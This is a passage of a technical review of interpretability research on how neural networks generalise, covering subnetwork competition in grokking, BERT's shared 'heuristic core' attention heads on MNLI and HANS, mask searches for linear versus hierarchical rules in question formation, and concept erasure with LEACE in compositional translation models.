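Training included weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. The network soon got every training example right, while its accuracy on test inputs stayed near 50%. Much later, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

To see which neurons produced the predictions at each stage, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons one by one, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights. They looked for the smallest group of remaining neurons that gave the same prediction as the full network on every input in a dataset. They called the size of this group the "effective sparsity". The name is confusing because a higher number means a less sparse subnetwork. Bhaskar and colleagues call the corresponding quantity "effective size", the size of the smallest subnetwork that matches the full model within a set margin. In the parity experiment,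 size is counted in neurons and the margin is zero.

Effective size fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Merrill and colleagues traced these neurons back through training. Their weights were about as large as those of the other neurons until shortly before the jump, when they began to grow rapidly while most other neurons' weights shrank. This growth can make the network effectively sparse because the output is a sum, so a few very large terms can determine its sign whatever the small terms add up to.

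The small subnetwork's predictions on the test inputs came to match the full network's at the same time, while the remaining neurons' predictions matched the full network's less and less. This shift in control of the output, from a large group of neurons to a small, largely separate one, is the evidence for competition. The same pattern appeared with weaker weight decay and with four relevant positions instead of three.

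The growth of the weights does not explain why these particular neurons generalise. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a network to add numbers modulo 67 (keeping only the remainder after division by 67). Once it had generalised, they kept only the largest weights, reset them to their starting values and trained again. The pruned network generalised almost as soon as it had fitted the training data. A full network with starting weights of the same overall size did not generalise faster than usual, and neither did networks that other pruning methods had made equally sparse, so the advantage came from which connections remained.

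### Why six or eight neurons are enough

Three numbers that are each +1 or −1 can form eight patterns, and a single neuron can detect any one of them. For example, the neuron

$$h = \max(0,\; x_a + x_b - x_c - 2)$$

detects the pattern (+1, +1, −1). For that pattern, the first three terms add up to 3, so $h = 1$. For every other pattern they add up to 1 or less, so $h = 0$. A network with eight such neurons can compute parity by giving each an output weight of +1 or −1, according to the right answer for its pattern.

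Merrill and colleagues also proved that six neurons are enough. Four neurons, each with an output weight of +10, detect the four patterns whose answer is +1. The other two each have an output weight of −1 and cover two of the remaining patterns. One of these two is active whenever $x_c = +1$, unless $x_a$ and $x_b$ are both +1. It is therefore also active on one pattern whose answer is +1, but there the neuron with the weight of +10 outweighs it.

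Because the networks always ended up with six or eight neurons, Merrill and colleagues speculate that they use a variant of one of these two constructions. The match in size is weak evidence for that. A third construction needs only four neurons, which use the sum $x_a + x_b + x_c$ instead of detecting patterns, but none of the networks learned it. A network's size is therefore not enough to identify which algorithm it uses to compute parity. That would require checking which patterns activate each surviving neuron.

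The large early subnetwork may also do more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition and modular division. Before grokking, accuracy was near zero on unseen division problems but above chance on unseen addition problems. Addition accuracy roughly equalled the share of test problems that the network could solve by swapping the two numbers and recalling the answer from training, so the network had apparently learned that $a+b=b+a$ before it learned to add.

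### What the explanation predicts for BERT

BERT shows a similar delay during fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, although three or four are usually enough. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. BERT-base averaged 62.5% over all of HANS, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that their model's accuracy on HANS rose after its accuracy on MNLI had levelled off.

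If competition between subnetworks caused this delay, as in the parity network, the subnetworks that generalise should consist of largely different heads from those that do not. Effective size should also fall as generalisation begins, when a small subnetwork takes over from a large one.

However, Tu and colleagues found a cause for the delay that weakens the parallel with grokking. The parity network had already fitted all its training examples when it began to generalise, but BERT had not. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in the MNLI training set that contradict the word-overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, evidently using a narrower definition. BERT learned such pairs slowly, and its training loss on pairs with at least 80% overlap and no entailment took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

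These rare examples were also essential. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training set, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models they tested did little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. So BERT's late improvement on HANS seems to come largely from learning the training examples that contradict the heuristic. The training data in the parity task contain no comparable minority of examples for the network to learn late.

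### Nine heads in every subnetwork

To test the first prediction, Bhaskar and colleagues counted how often each of BERT's 144 heads appeared in the twelve MNLI subnetworks at 50% sparsity and in the twelve at 70%. The subnetworks at 70% hardly generalise. Nine heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, and heads that were common at one sparsity tended to be common at the other, with a rank correlation of 0.82. On the paraphrase task QQP, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork. In RoBERTa, eleven heads appeared in all twelve subnetworks.

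Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core, and compare their number with what chance would produce. If each of the twelve searches at 70% sparsity kept a random 30% of the heads, a given head would survive all of them with a probability of $0.3^{12}$. The expected number of heads to do so would be

$$144 \times 0.3^{12} \approx 0.00008.$$

Nine shared heads is far more than random selection would produce, but random selection is a very weak baseline. All the searches pruned the same frozen model, with the same loss and the same MNLI data. If some heads matter for MNLI, any method that can find useful heads will keep them nearly every time. The comparison therefore rules out only that the searches picked heads at random. The overlap itself is more informative, because it is evidence against separate subnetworks for the heuristic and for the better behaviour. However, this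 evidence covers only the subnetworks that a search guided by MNLI can find, and a transformer can contain two rules that only other data would separate.

It is also unclear whether another copy of BERT would have the same core. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT with five seeds on each of nine tasks, then pruned each copy using importance scores instead of a learned mask. The surviving heads overlapped only weakly between seeds, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15 to 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most heads had low importance scores at any given stage of pruning, so removing any one of them would have worked about equally well.

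On the other hand, five of the eight heads in the QQP core are also among the nine in the MNLI core, although the two models were fine-tuned separately. Random sets of these sizes would share half a head on average. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the shared heads may already have detected repeated words in the pretrained BERT, but they did not test this.

A more demanding test compares a subnetwork's performance with that of the rest of the model. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) does this for language models trained on an artificial formal language before English. It uses the pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues to find a subnetwork from the first stage of training. After the second stage, that subnetwork still does better at language modelling and grammar than both the components outside it and randomly chosen subnetworks. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report how the nine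 heads in BERT's core perform without the other 135, or how those 135 perform without the nine.

### Effective size rises instead of falling

To test the second prediction, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned versions of BERT saved at intervals during fine-tuning. They pruned each version at sparsities 5% apart, using three seeds for each, and recorded the highest sparsity at which accuracy stayed within 3% of its value before pruning. They did this separately for MNLI, HANS and an equal mixture of the two.

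Effective size stayed roughly constant on MNLI but rose steeply on HANS and on the mixture as BERT began to generalise. The nine core heads were also in the subnetworks of the version saved just before the rise. BERT therefore seems to have kept its early heads and begun to use others as well, whereas the parity network largely replaced one set of neurons with another.

The rise in effective size is weaker evidence against competition than it looks. While BERT still gets nearly all the misleading pairs wrong, any small subnetwork that follows the heuristic will match its accuracy on them. Once BERT gets many of them right, a subnetwork must also get many right to match it, so effective size could fall only if the better behaviour needed fewer heads than the heuristic. The parity network first memorised answers, which takes many neurons, so almost any general rule would have been smaller.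 The word-overlap heuristic may need few heads, so a larger, more accurate subnetwork could compete with it and win while effective size still rose.

The measured sizes are also only upper bounds, because the search may have missed smaller subnetworks. The same nine heads are present before and after BERT generalises. This is better evidence against the idea that one subnetwork completely replaces another, because it does not depend on which solution is larger.

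### What happens without the core heads

Bhaskar and colleagues also examined where the nine heads attend. Four attend between words that occur in both sentences, such as "doctor" in the premise and in the hypothesis. Others attend to the previous or next token, and heads in the higher layers often attend to the separator token between the two sentences. These patterns are roughly what one would expect from parts of a word-overlap heuristic. If the heads did nothing but implement that heuristic, removing them should improve BERT's performance on HANS.

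For some of the heads, the opposite happened. The table shows accuracy (%) after Bhaskar and colleagues removed three core heads from the full model, individually and all together. L4.H0 means head 0 in layer 4.

| Test | Full model | Without L2.H5 | Without L3.H7 | Without L4.H0 | Without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 80.4 |
| Subject–object swaps | 86.7 | 70.3 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 3.6 |
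| Prepositional phrases | 73.5 | 58.6 | 60.2 | 41.8 | 11.1 |
| "If" sentences | 33.0 | 28.5 | 28.2 | 21.2 | 20.1 |
| "Believed" sentences | 33.4 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 |

Removing L4.H0 alone roughly halved accuracy on the swaps and barely affected MNLI. Removing a head from outside the core lowered accuracy on the swaps by only 0.5 points on average. With all three core heads removed, BERT got almost every swap wrong, but its accuracy on MNLI fell by only 2.9 points. L4.H0 was also the most important core head for QQP, and removing it lowered accuracy on the misleading PAWS pairs from 14.8% to 3.3%. The effects in RoBERTa were smaller. The largest came from removing L6.H11, which lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on the swaps and 19.3 on the prepositional phrases.

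Bhaskar and colleagues describe the drops as superadditive, meaning that removing the three heads together does more harm than the sum of removing each one separately. Their figures support this for the two kinds of sentence that target word overlap, but not for the two that target the complete-phrase heuristic. On the swaps, the separate drops of 16.4, 18.1 and 41.3 points add up to 75.8, and the joint drop is 83.1.

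| Sentence type | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop | Accuracy if log-odds effects add up | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swaps | 75.8 | 83.1 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Prepositional phrases | 59.9 | 62.4 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| "If" sentences | 21.1 | 12.9 | 14.8 | 20.1 |
| "Believed" sentences | 40.9 | 28.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Adding up drops in percentage points can mislead, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. On the "believed" sentences, the full model's accuracy is 33.4%, and the separate drops add up to more than that, so the joint drop could not have matched their sum. The last two columns therefore use log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is accuracy as a proportion. Log-odds have no lower limit, so one can add up the three separate effects on that scale and convert the result back to an accuracy.

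On this scale, the joint effect almost exactly equals the sum of the separate effects for the "believed" sentences. It is still larger than the sum for the swaps and the prepositional phrases, and smaller for the "if" sentences. The floor at zero cannot explain the "if" result, since accuracy was still at 20.1%. With L4.H0 already gone, removing the other two heads lowered accuracy by only another 1.1 points. The superadditive pattern therefore holds for only some of the sentence types. It is real for the swaps and plausible for the prepositional phrases, where the excess of 2.5 points could be noise in a test of 1,000 sentences.

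The nine heads also behave differently from one another. Removing L10.H10 lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.8 points and raised it on the "if" sentences from 33.0% to 41.1%. L8.H11 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The name "heuristic core" fits these two heads well, because BERT relies on them for MNLI and they push it towards the wrong answer on some misleading pairs, but it fits L4.H0 badly. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that removing the heuristic components cannot make BERT more robust. That is right for the three early heads in the table, but removing L10.H10 raises accuracy on two of the four sentence types, though it lowers it by 2.0 points on the swaps and 1.3 on the prepositional phrases.

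### Whether other heads build on the core

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT generalises by adding heads that use the core's outputs to compute more complex features. Part of this follows from the results. The subnetworks at 70% sparsity contain all nine core heads but fail on the swaps, so the core alone is not sufficient. The full model also fails on the swaps when three of the core heads are removed, so those three are jointly necessary. BERT must therefore be combining them with something outside the core.

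How BERT combines these heads is an open question. L4.H0 may mark "doctor" as a repeated word, and a head in layer 7 may use that mark to compare the word's role in the two sentences. In that case, the later head builds on the core. But the two heads could also work independently, each adding its own evidence to the residual stream, with BERT predicting "not entailed" only when it has both. Removing L4.H0 would do equal damage in either case.

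L4.H0 might even do most of the computation itself. Suppose it attends from "doctor" in the hypothesis to "doctor" in the premise, where the residual stream already represents the word as the subject. If it copies that information across, the next MLP layer can detect that the doctor is the subject of the premise but the object of the hypothesis. The head's attention pattern would still look like simple word matching, because attention patterns show where a head reads from but not what it copies.

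Superadditivity is also inconclusive. Bhaskar and colleagues take it as a sign that heads outside the core rely on the core, but it is at least as good a sign that the three early heads are partly redundant with one another. They also include no control that removes three heads from outside the core at once. Pruning generally reduces accuracy on HANS more than on MNLI, so such a control could also show a sizeable drop.

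To show that a later head builds on L4.H0, one would have to interrupt the connection between them while leaving the rest of L4.H0's influence intact. Bhaskar and colleagues did not trace connections, and acknowledge that they did not look for circuits with individually interpretable parts. No later study appears to have traced the connections for these nine heads.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues ran tests of this kind on a much smaller transformer, with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each prompt showed two labelled handwritten characters, then a third character from the same class as one of them. The model first learned to find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label. Later in training, it instead recalled the third character's usual label and looked for that label in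 the prompt.

An attention head computes queries and keys, which together determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies. Singh and colleagues blocked the influence of layer 1 on each of these in layer 2. The later strategy's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 59.3% when they blocked the influence on the values and to 57.5% for the keys, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It fell only to 95.4% for the queries. So layer 2 depends on layer 1 mainly for its keys and values.

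Their results also show that strategies can compete while sharing parts. The later strategy displaced the earlier one, yet both used the same layer 2 heads. When Singh and colleagues put the final layer 2 weights into checkpoints from earlier in training, those checkpoints mostly behaved as before, including the ones that still used the earlier strategy. The change was in layer 1, where heads that had attended to the previous token now attended to the current one. In BERT, a heuristic and a better rule could likewise share the nine core heads and still compete to determine the answer.

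### Mechanisms that keep changing

Effective size may also depend on when in training one measures it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia language models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". Pythia 1B already got 99.0% of the test pairs right at step 2,000 of 143,000. Yao and colleagues measured how many neurons at the subject's position they needed for at least half of the effect on the verb. This number tended to fall during the first half of training in Pythia 1B and in most of ten copies of the smaller Pythia 410M, although accuracy hardly changed. It later rose again in two of the ten copies, at the same points where the training loss spiked.

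The attention heads also changed. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about singular and plural at first, and L13.H7 took over later. Yao and colleagues traced the connections by changing a neuron's activation twice, the second time holding constant what a particular head received from it. Any effect that disappeared the second time must have travelled through that head. By the end of training, most of the neurons they traced had switched from L15.H7 to L13.H7. Much of the circuit's early part survived, but its route to the verb changed. This pattern fits neither a contest between separate subnetworks nor a fixed core of heads.

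The circuit shrank after the behaviour was stable, but BERT's effective size grew while accuracy on HANS was still improving, so the two results do not contradict each other. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for five epochs, whereas Tu and colleagues saw accuracy on HANS rise until about the tenth, so BERT's effective size might start to fall again with longer fine-tuning.

The solutions that emerge from grokking do not always stay small. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 53 and looked for an "algorithmic core" in each. Such a core is a set of directions in a layer's activations, not a set of heads, and must be both sufficient and necessary for the task. Compact cores formed when the models began to generalise, around epoch 800. With continued weight decay, they grew from about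 15 dimensions to about 50 by epoch 20,000, but they stayed compact when Schiffman switched off weight decay at epoch 900.

It seems odd that a penalty on large weights should make a solution spread out, but the arithmetic is simple. One can add modulo 53 by moving around a circle, like the hand of a clock with 53 hours. The model can use circles with 26 different step sizes, and any one of them is enough. Write $\alpha_k$ for how strongly the model uses circle $k$, and $\psi_k$ for how much that circle helps to separate the right answer from a wrong one. Weight decay then favours the solution to

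$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \sum_k \alpha_k^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k\psi_k \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the separation needed to answer correctly. If two circles are equally helpful, using one at strength 1 costs $1^2 = 1$, and using both at strength ½ costs only $¼ + ¼ = ½$. The cheapest solution uses all 26, each in proportion to $\psi_k$. In the parity network, Merrill and colleagues credited weight decay with making the solution sparse. In modular addition, where many equivalent solutions can share the work, it has the opposite effect once the model has generalised.

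The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same throughout this growth, but the number Schiffman had to remove before the model failed increased. At epoch 2,000, for example, 10 dimensions were enough to do the task, but Schiffman had to remove 18 to make the model fail. Pretrained language models showed a similar gap on a task that involves choosing the right name to complete a sentence, where 6 to 51 dimensions were sufficient but 16 to 143 had to be removed to cause failure.

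Effective size measures what is sufficient, so redundant copies should not increase it if the search discards them. Redundancy is therefore not an obvious explanation for the rise in effective size in BERT. But it could distort the ablation results, because a head outside the core may seem dispensable when ablated alone only because other heads do the same job.

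## Question formation and translation: choosing a subnetwork with the generalisation data

Bhaskar and colleagues fitted every mask to BERT's own predictions on MNLI, so the search did not select for any particular behaviour on HANS. Researchers can instead decide how a subnetwork should treat unfamiliar sentences and search for a mask that produces that behaviour. Such searches have found subnetworks that generalise almost perfectly inside models that generalise badly. It is much harder to tell whether the model already had the better behaviour or the search assembled it.

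### Two rules for making a question

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions, such as "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" The hard part is choosing which auxiliary verb ("do", "does", "don't" or "doesn't") to put first. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary.

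The hierarchical and linear rules both give the right question for "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". They give different questions for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", because its first auxiliary is in the relative clause "who doesn't sing". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

The 50,000 training questions fit both rules, since none of the original statements has a relative clause on its subject. In another 50,000 training examples, the model only has to copy a statement. Some of these statements have a relative clause on the subject, so the model sees such sentences in training but never has to turn one into a question. The generalisation test has 10,000 sentences for which the two rules produce different questions, and the score is the share of questions that begin with the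 right auxiliary. The linear rule scores 0%, and guessing among the four auxiliaries scores 25%.

Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from scratch, each with six layers of eight heads and 18 million parameters. Models trained to predict every word of the statement and the question averaged about 75% on the generalisation test over five seeds, and some reached 100%. They had mastered the familiar sentences much earlier in training. Models trained with four other objectives, most of which scored only the answer, generalised less well on this task. The best of these objectives averaged 60%, even after the researchers varied the models' size.

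### Three searches on one checkpoint

Ahuja and colleagues took a model after 15,000 of its 300,000 training steps, when it scored 30% on the generalisation test, and froze its weights. They gave each of its 48 heads a switch and trained the switches much as in the BERT experiments, except that turning a switch off set the head's output to zero. The loss covered only the question's first auxiliary, plus a penalty for each head kept. They trained the switches under three objectives.

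| Objective of the search | Subnetwork's score on the generalisation test |
|---|---|
| Low loss on the training data | 23% |
| Low loss on 100 generalisation sentences | 100% |
| Low loss on the training data and high loss on 100 generalisation sentences | 0% |

The search on training data alone most resembles the one Bhaskar and colleagues ran on BERT, and had a similar outcome. It removed about 80% of the heads, kept the model's accuracy on familiar sentences and lost some generalisation. The other two objectives, applied to the same frozen model, produced subnetworks at opposite extremes of generalisation. The subnetwork that scored 0% on generalisation still got every familiar sentence right, and Ahuja and colleagues describe its behaviour as equivalent to the linear rule.

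A score of 0% does not quite establish that the subnetwork follows the linear rule, because a subnetwork that never picks the main verb's auxiliary might be picking one that is not in the sentence. A second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present, gives cleaner evidence. In this task, the linear rule makes each verb agree with the nearest preceding noun, so "my zebras by the yak swam" becomes "my zebras by the yak swims". Maximising the loss was unstable on this task, so Ahuja and colleagues rewrote some of the answers to follow the linear rule and fitted a mask to those. They again found one subnetwork for each rule.

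The score of 100% is also ambiguous, because a subnetwork that always moved the *last* auxiliary would achieve it. In the generalisation sentences for question formation, the only relative clause is on the subject, so the last auxiliary is always the right one to move. The same subnetwork would fail on familiar sentences such as the one about the dogs that do wait. Showing that a subnetwork follows the hierarchical rule therefore requires high accuracy on both kinds of sentence, which Ahuja and colleagues tracked throughout training.

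They repeated the searches every 1,000 steps. A subnetwork following the linear rule first appeared at about step 6,000, and one following the hierarchical rule at about step 9,000. The searches kept finding both for most of the rest of training, though they occasionally missed the linear one during the first third. By the end, the full model mostly followed the hierarchical rule, but the search could still extract a subnetwork that never followed it.

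### Random networks and unambiguous data

A search that can produce opposite behaviours from one model might be able to produce them from any model. To test this, Ahuja and colleagues ran all three searches on networks with random weights, and all three failed.

Ahuja and colleagues also trained new models on the original 100,000 examples plus 10,000 questions that fit only the hierarchical rule. These models generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and the search for a linear subnetwork no longer worked. The researchers tried 128 combinations of learning rate, penalty and search length in case they had tuned the search badly, but the lowest score they could reach was 25%, the same as guessing. In the reverse experiment, they added 10,000 questions that fit only the linear rule, and the search for a hierarchical subnetwork failed as well. Later in training, that search did find subnetworks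 that scored higher on the generalisation test, but these did very badly on familiar sentences.

These results support their view that two rules coexist in the model because the training data fit both. Models with 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer contained both subnetworks, but the searches found neither in models with one head per layer. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that separate subnetworks may need enough heads to develop. However, a six-layer model with one head per layer has only six heads to switch on or off. That allows 64 masks, and all but one of them remove the attention from at least one whole layer. Both rules could be present in the same six heads even if no mask can separate them. The full one-head models did generalise, with an average of about 70%, compared with 60% for the models with four heads per layer.

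None of this explains why the hierarchical rule usually wins in the full model. For that, Ahuja and colleagues turned to a simpler task, making verbs agree with their subjects, and compared grammars that could have generated the training data. They scored each grammar $G$ on the data $D$ by

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\,p(G),$$

where $p(G)$ is higher for simpler grammars. With 120 types of sentence, the hierarchical grammar beat the linear one, with a log score of −1006 against −1235, and transformers trained on these sentences followed the hierarchical rule. With only 12 types, a crude grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other scored best, and the transformers showed no preference for either rule. Ahuja and colleagues present this as a correlation and make no claim that the models represent these grammars internally.

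### Subnetwork probing and an unseen sentence structure

Researchers often test whether a model has some piece of linguistic knowledge by using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict, say, each word's part of speech from the model's activations. But a classifier with enough parameters can learn the task by itself, in which case a high score is little evidence about what the model knows. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) proposed subnetwork probing as an alternative. This method freezes the model's weights and learns a mask over them, together with a simple output classifier, to do the task as well as possible. As in other mask searches, a penalty favours smaller subnetworks.

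Cao and colleagues tested the method on BERT, using a switch for each neuron. On dependency parsing, which means finding which words depend on which, their subnetworks scored 86.9%, compared with 76.7% for a conventional probe. When they reset all of BERT's weights to random values, the scores fell to 39.8% and 42.8%. A good probe should show this gap, scoring high on the trained model and low on the random one. The gap is much smaller for easier tasks such as identifying parts of speech, where the subnetworks scored 93.4% on the trained model and 71.5% on the random one.

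Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used the method to look for compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar words and structures. They trained transformers from scratch on English-to-Japanese translation and on semantic parsing, which converts a sentence into a logical formula. In training, a phrase such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". One generalisation test attached such phrases to indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") and the other to subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

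Kumon and Yanaka then split the generalisation sentences into two parts, one to train a mask for each structure and the other to test the resulting subnetwork. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were correct in every detail, averaged over three runs.

| Task and unseen structure | Full model | Subnetwork | Subnetwork on familiar structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 | 99.8 |
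| Translation, subject | 0.0 | 57.0 | 96.5 |
| Semantic parsing, indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| Semantic parsing, subject | 0.1 | 12.4 | 98.3 |

Results were much weaker for phrases that modify subjects, and in translation they also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. One reason may be that no training sentence had such a phrase near its beginning, so the models had to handle a new position as well as a new grammatical role.

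### Erasing syntax from the subnetwork

A subnetwork that translates 91% of the new sentences correctly might combine phrases by general rules, or it might use a trick that happens to work. Kumon and Yanaka tried to distinguish these possibilities by removing information about syntax from the subnetwork's activations and checking what it could still do.

They used a method from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) that makes it impossible for any linear classifier to detect a chosen concept, such as "this word begins a phrase". Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can't detect a concept exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, for example for words that begin a phrase and words that don't. Equal averages are enough because, when the loss function is convex, a linear classifier's average loss on a group of words is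 at least its loss on the group's average activation. If all the groups have the same average, the classifier can therefore do no better than give every word the same answer.

Many edits would equalise the averages, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector and $\mathbb{E}[x]$ is its average. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations to vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula therefore subtracts the part of the activation that carries linear information about the concept.

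Erasing a concept at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can recompute it. Belrose and colleagues therefore use a method they call concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in order and fits each edit to activations already changed by the earlier edits. When they scrubbed parts of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, which they attribute to damage to other useful information.

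Kumon and Yanaka first removed all information about constituency, meaning where phrases begin and end. In the subnetworks for phrases that modify indirect objects, accuracy on the unseen structure then fell almost to zero in both tasks, which shows that these subnetworks rely on syntax. Removing information about which words depend on which had the same effect in semantic parsing, but not in translation.

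Kumon and Yanaka then removed only the constituency information about phrases modifying indirect objects. They reasoned that accuracy should again fall to zero if the subnetwork handled these phrases compositionally, but it fell by much less. They conclude that the subnetwork also has a non-compositional way of getting these sentences right. Repeating the analysis throughout training gave them signs of when this second method arises. In translation, the intact subnetwork kept improving through all 500 epochs, but its accuracy without certain syntactic information barely changed after epoch 200. The part of its ability that did not depend on this information seems to have developed early, and the rest gradually.

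The evidence that the subnetwork needs syntax is stronger than the evidence that it also uses something else. LEACE removes only linear information, by making the average activations for different kinds of word equal. If a neuron is always at 0 for one kind of word and equally often at −1 and +1 for another, the averages are equal, but an MLP layer can easily tell the words apart. Kumon and Yanaka reply that removing all the syntax nearly destroyed the subnetwork's performance, so most of the syntax it uses must be linear. That is reasonable for syntax as a whole, but the subnetwork could still use nonlinear information about one narrow kind of phrase.

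They also trained linear probes on the scrubbed activations, and in almost every case the probes labelled all the words correctly in 0% of sentences. This is a lenient check, because a probe that got half the words right, with independent errors, would label a whole ten-word sentence correctly only 0.1% of the time. Linear probes also cannot detect non-linear information.

The result also has a compositional explanation. A model with a general rule would treat "in the room" the same way wherever it occurs. Removing what is specific to indirect objects might leave enough general information about phrases for that rule to work. Kumon and Yanaka call whatever survives the erasure "non-compositional", but they do not identify what the subnetwork does in those cases.

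Two other results from Kumon and Yanaka fit the idea of a partly general rule. In the subnetworks for phrases modifying subjects, removing information about phrases modifying *direct objects* raised accuracy considerably, especially in semantic parsing. The subnetworks had apparently linked such phrases too closely to the position they occupied in training. In a separate experiment, Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which relative clauses modified direct and indirect objects. The full model's accuracy on phrases such as "the girl in the room" then improved by about 40%. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when they removed the information about phrases modifying indirect objects, so the improvement depended on syntactic information.

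### What a mask can create

All these searches train the mask on the kind of sentence meant to test generalisation, although the weights were not trained on such sentences. A successful search therefore shows that a subnetwork with the desired behaviour exists. How much more it shows depends on how much the mask could have contributed to that behaviour.

With 48 switches, there are $2^{48}$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, possible masks, which is too few to memorise 100 sentences. If each sentence has two candidate auxiliaries, there are $2^{100}$ ways to choose one for every sentence, and the masks can produce at most $2^{48}$ of them. A mask that gets all 100 right, and thousands of other sentences too, must rely on some regularity in what the heads compute.

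The masks in the translation study had no such limit, because Kumon and Yanaka gave every weight its own switch and kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in most layers. They argue that such a mask learns little of the task by itself, and cite Cao and colleagues. But Cao and colleagues' comparison with random models used one switch per neuron, which means 768 switches instead of 589,824 for a 768-by-768 weight matrix. Bhaskar and colleagues avoided masks over single weights because such masks can produce behaviour quite unlike the original model's. A theorem about pruning random transformers makes this danger precise.

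Kumon and Yanaka report no control with random networks. Ahuja and colleagues did run one, but this control rules out only that the mask can build the behaviour from random weights. A trained network contains useful parts that a random one lacks, and a mask may be able to assemble them into something new. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Zhao, Lin and colleagues deliberately used masks to teach BERT and two related models new tasks, including sentence classification and reading comprehension. They learned which weights to switch off and left the others unchanged. The masked models performed about as well as models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and starting with only 3% to 10% of the weights switched off generally worked well.

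Liu and colleagues obtained a stronger result on HANS by including HANS-type examples in the data for training a mask. The resulting subnetworks of a fine-tuned BERT reached nearly 100% on HANS at sparsities from 20% to 70%, with MNLI accuracy close to the full model's. They then repeated the search on a pretrained BERT that had never been fine-tuned on MNLI. Its subnetworks also scored very high on HANS, though they did worse on MNLI. Since this BERT had not been trained to judge entailment, the mask must have supplied much of the solution. Liu and colleagues take the result as evidence that BERT contains nearly unbiased subnetworks. It does, but it also contains subnetworks for many behaviours that the full model does not show.

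The best control in the question-formation study uses models trained on unambiguous data. These models were fully trained and good at the task, so they had plenty of useful parts, but none of the 128 versions of the search found a subnetwork in them that followed the linear rule. Masking heads evidently can't always produce the rule the search targets, so the linear subnetwork in the original models reflects something they learned from ambiguous data.

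The timeline gives reason to doubt that the full model uses the subnetwork the search finds. At about step 9,000, the search could already extract a hierarchical subnetwork that scored 100% on the generalisation sentences, while the full model scored 5%. The full model contained all of that subnetwork's heads, but they had almost no effect on its answers to these sentences. Ahuja and colleagues describe the hierarchical and linear subnetworks as competing throughout training, but their results show only that the search can find both throughout. To establish competition, they would need to intervene on the full model, for example by removing heads that belong only to the hierarchical subnetwork and checking whether the model falls back on the linear rule.

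### Coexisting rules and shared heads

The searches on question formation found subnetworks for two opposed rules, while those on BERT found nine heads that every subnetwork shared. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

| | BERT on MNLI | Question formation | Translation and semantic parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before training on the task | Pretrained | Random | Random |
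| Each switch controls | A head or MLP layer | A head | A single weight |
| Removed parts become | Their average output | Zero | Zero |
| The mask's target | The full model's predictions on familiar data | Right or wrong answers on chosen data | Right answers, including on unseen structures |

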